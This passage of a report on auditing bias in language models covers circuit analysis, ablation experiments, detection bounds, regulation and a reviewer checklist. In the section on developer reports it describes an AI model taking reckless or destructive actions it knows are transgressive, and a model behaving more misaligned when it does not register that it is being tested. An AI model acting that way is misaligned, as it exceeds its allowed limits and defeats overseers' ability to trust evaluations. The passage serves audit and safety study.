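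Alam's first explanation of the heads, that they tracked response length, was wrong. The map of head scores had a correlation of −0.950 with a map based only on response length, and several other correlations also supported this explanation. Alam then wrote prompts that produced long unfair answers and short fair ones. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores. Across all the prompts, the choice of prompt explained 64%. An auditor who suspects that a circuit tracks something other than its label should therefore vary the two separately.

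A repair can also harm other groups. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) ablated four heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The overall gender-bias score fell from 0.381 to 0.362 and accuracy rose slightly. But of the 19 image classes with significant gender bias, 11 improved and 7 got worse. Ablating one of the heads also slightly increased age bias for images of guards.

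Removing part of an attention head's output may do less damage than removing all of it. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) removes only a four-dimensional part, because a head that responds to gendered pronouns may also help the model track whom those pronouns refer to.

### Looking for a mechanism that may be absent

To check that the head-ablation method could find a real effect, Alam used it on heads that score highly on fair answers, which in this test are mostly refusals to choose a group. Ablating these heads changed 8 answers in Qwen and 13 in Llama from fair to unfair, and none from unfair to fair. The method can therefore detect an effect with only 80 questions, so its failure to find heads that cause unfair answers is more informative.

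An auditor can also plant a mechanism in a copy of the model to measure how often the search detects it. Suppose the auditor trains the copy to favour applicants from one college, and the search detects this preference on 40 of the 50 prompts where the copy uses it. The detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to 67%. If the same search finds no such preference in the original model on 300 random applications, the usual upper bound on how often the model uses it is 1%. Dividing by 67% to allow for missed cases raises the bound to about 1.5%. A mechanism that developed in ordinary training may be harder to detect than a planted one, in which case 1.5% is too low.

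### What developers report about model internals

Developers already use models' internals to study sets of transcripts, mainly for safety. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing its tests of the model, that it had tried attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

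In one of the experiments, researchers inhibited the model's representations of being in a test and reran a whole set of automated audits of its behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result, a modest increase in some misaligned behaviour, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts. Ordinary tests may therefore slightly understate how readily the model assists misuse in deployment. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including with real users.

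*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes features from one middle layer with labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". Researchers used gradients to find which features mattered. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that the actions are transgressive. The conclusion about awareness depends on the internal representations being labeled correctly. None of these findings is a class-level circuit reported with its frequency in a stated class of inputs.

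Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable parts. It now focuses more on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Regulators can probably expect more evidence from this kind of monitoring than from complete circuits.

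### What the law requires

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the documentation for high-risk systems to include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) quotes these passages from the Act as amended in 2026. None of these provisions requires evidence about circuits, but a class-level circuit could support a description of a system's general logic. An explanation under Article 86 concerns a decision about one person, so a per-prompt circuit would be more relevant there.

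The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models unless they can show that a model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to models, begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An evaluator with enough access could test a circuit, but the code doesn't require such a test.

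California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports, but it doesn't prescribe circuit analysis. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that checking claims about catastrophic capabilities under this law would take mechanistic evidence and some access to model internals, though the law requires neither. State laws define audits differently, so an auditor should check the wording of the relevant law before treating a circuit as required or sufficient.

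Mahale also tested whether circuits are consistent enough for a company to file with a regulator. The test covered 15,840 combinations of published settings on IOI in GPT-2 small, and fixed code turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how spread out it is. About half of the combinations produced no circuit. Among the other 7,561, two randomly chosen combinations produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers.

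Even when the evaluation metric, the most influential setting, was kept the same, 59.4% of pairs disagreed. Much of the disagreement reflects circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, 27.1% of pairs disagreed. A third of the circuits had just ten edges, and tiny circuits tend to be unstable. A statement about how often gender changes a decision might well be more consistent than one about layers, but Mahale didn't test this.

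Mahale proposes a filing standard based on the same idea. The company would list every setting that a competent analyst could defend, publish the code that turns circuits into claims, and report the share of those settings that produce the most common claim. With a tolerance of 10%, that share would have to be at least 90%.

### When a cheaper test is enough

| Method | Access needed | What it can show | What it leaves open |
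|---|---|---|---|
| Paired behavioural test | Permission to run the model | How often changing an attribute changes the decision | How the model does it, and what happens on other inputs |
| Reading the model's reasoning | Written outputs | Reasons the model gives | Influences it doesn't mention |
| Probe | Activations | That a classifier can read the attribute from the activations | Whether the decision depends on it |
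| Editing a direction | Ability to change activations | Whether the decision depends on that direction | Which parts of the model carry the influence |
| Class-level circuit | Weights, and often an auxiliary network | Which nodes carry the influence | Influence that the circuit misses |

In the worked audit, the paired test alone gave the 8% figure. That test is enough for a regulator who only wants to know whether gender changes decisions, and it also works on a closed commercial model. Finding the circuit is worth the extra work when someone proposes to edit the model, or when the inputs that matter most are too rare or varied to test directly.

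A model's stated reasoning is a poor guide to what influenced its decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations that three commercial models gave for their hiring decisions and found no mention of race or gender, even where interview rates differed significantly between groups. They also found no mention in the explanations for 63 CVs on which a demographic cue changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

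Editing a direction may be enough to correct a bias. This takes far less work than tracing a circuit, and it has worked on much larger models than SHIFT has. A probe can suggest where to look for such a direction, but a model may represent an applicant's gender without using it in the decision.

### Access, prompts and model size

Outside auditors usually can't get the weights of the most capable commercial models. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but could apply their edit only to open models. An auditor can study an open model instead, but the findings may not apply to the commercial one. The developer can analyze the commercial model itself, but the auditor needs a way to check that analysis, such as supervised access or the right to choose interventions and see the raw results.

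The choice of prompts can largely determine the result, so the auditor should write the sampling rule and draw the final test prompts from usage records. The developer shouldn't see these prompts until the circuit is final. Privacy rules may prevent the auditor from doing this for job applications or medical questions. In that case the auditor can either have a third party draw the sample or limit the claim to synthetic prompts.

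Most of the evidence about class-level circuits comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. An auditor who relies on a circuit in a larger model should therefore repeat the controls on that model instead of citing results from small ones.

### A form for judging a submitted analysis

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence for a list of guidelines. Such a tool can detect a missing control, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the controls are adequate. The reviewer can answer each question below with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treat "unclear" as "no".

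| Question for the reviewer | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the submission say whether the mechanism exists, how common it is, whether it is absent, or whether it is the same across groups? | Return it for a precise claim |
| Does it identify the exact model version, including any compression and the system prompt? | Don't apply the claim to the deployed system |
| Could someone else draw new prompts from the stated class? | Limit the claim to the prompts tested |
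| Did someone other than the developer choose the final test prompts? | Ask for a fresh sample |
| Did the analysts fix the circuit and their definitions before the final test? | Treat the result as exploratory |
| Does an intervention on the original model support each causal statement? | Treat it as a correlation |
| Did they compare the circuit with at least 100 random sets, matched for layer and type of node? | Don't accept that these nodes are special |
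| Do they give results for separate groups of prompts, and test each group's circuit on the others? | Don't accept a claim of one shared mechanism |
| Do they report how the circuit and the claim vary across samples and defensible settings? | Don't rely on the particular nodes named |
| For a repair, do they count broken outputs separately and test other groups and abilities? | Don't accept that the repair is safe |
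| For a claim of absence, do they give a detection rate and an upper bound? | Record only that the search found nothing |
| Do they compare the circuit with a behavioural test or a simpler edit on the same prompts? | Ask what the circuit adds |
| **Strongest conclusion that the evidence supports, in one sentence:** | |
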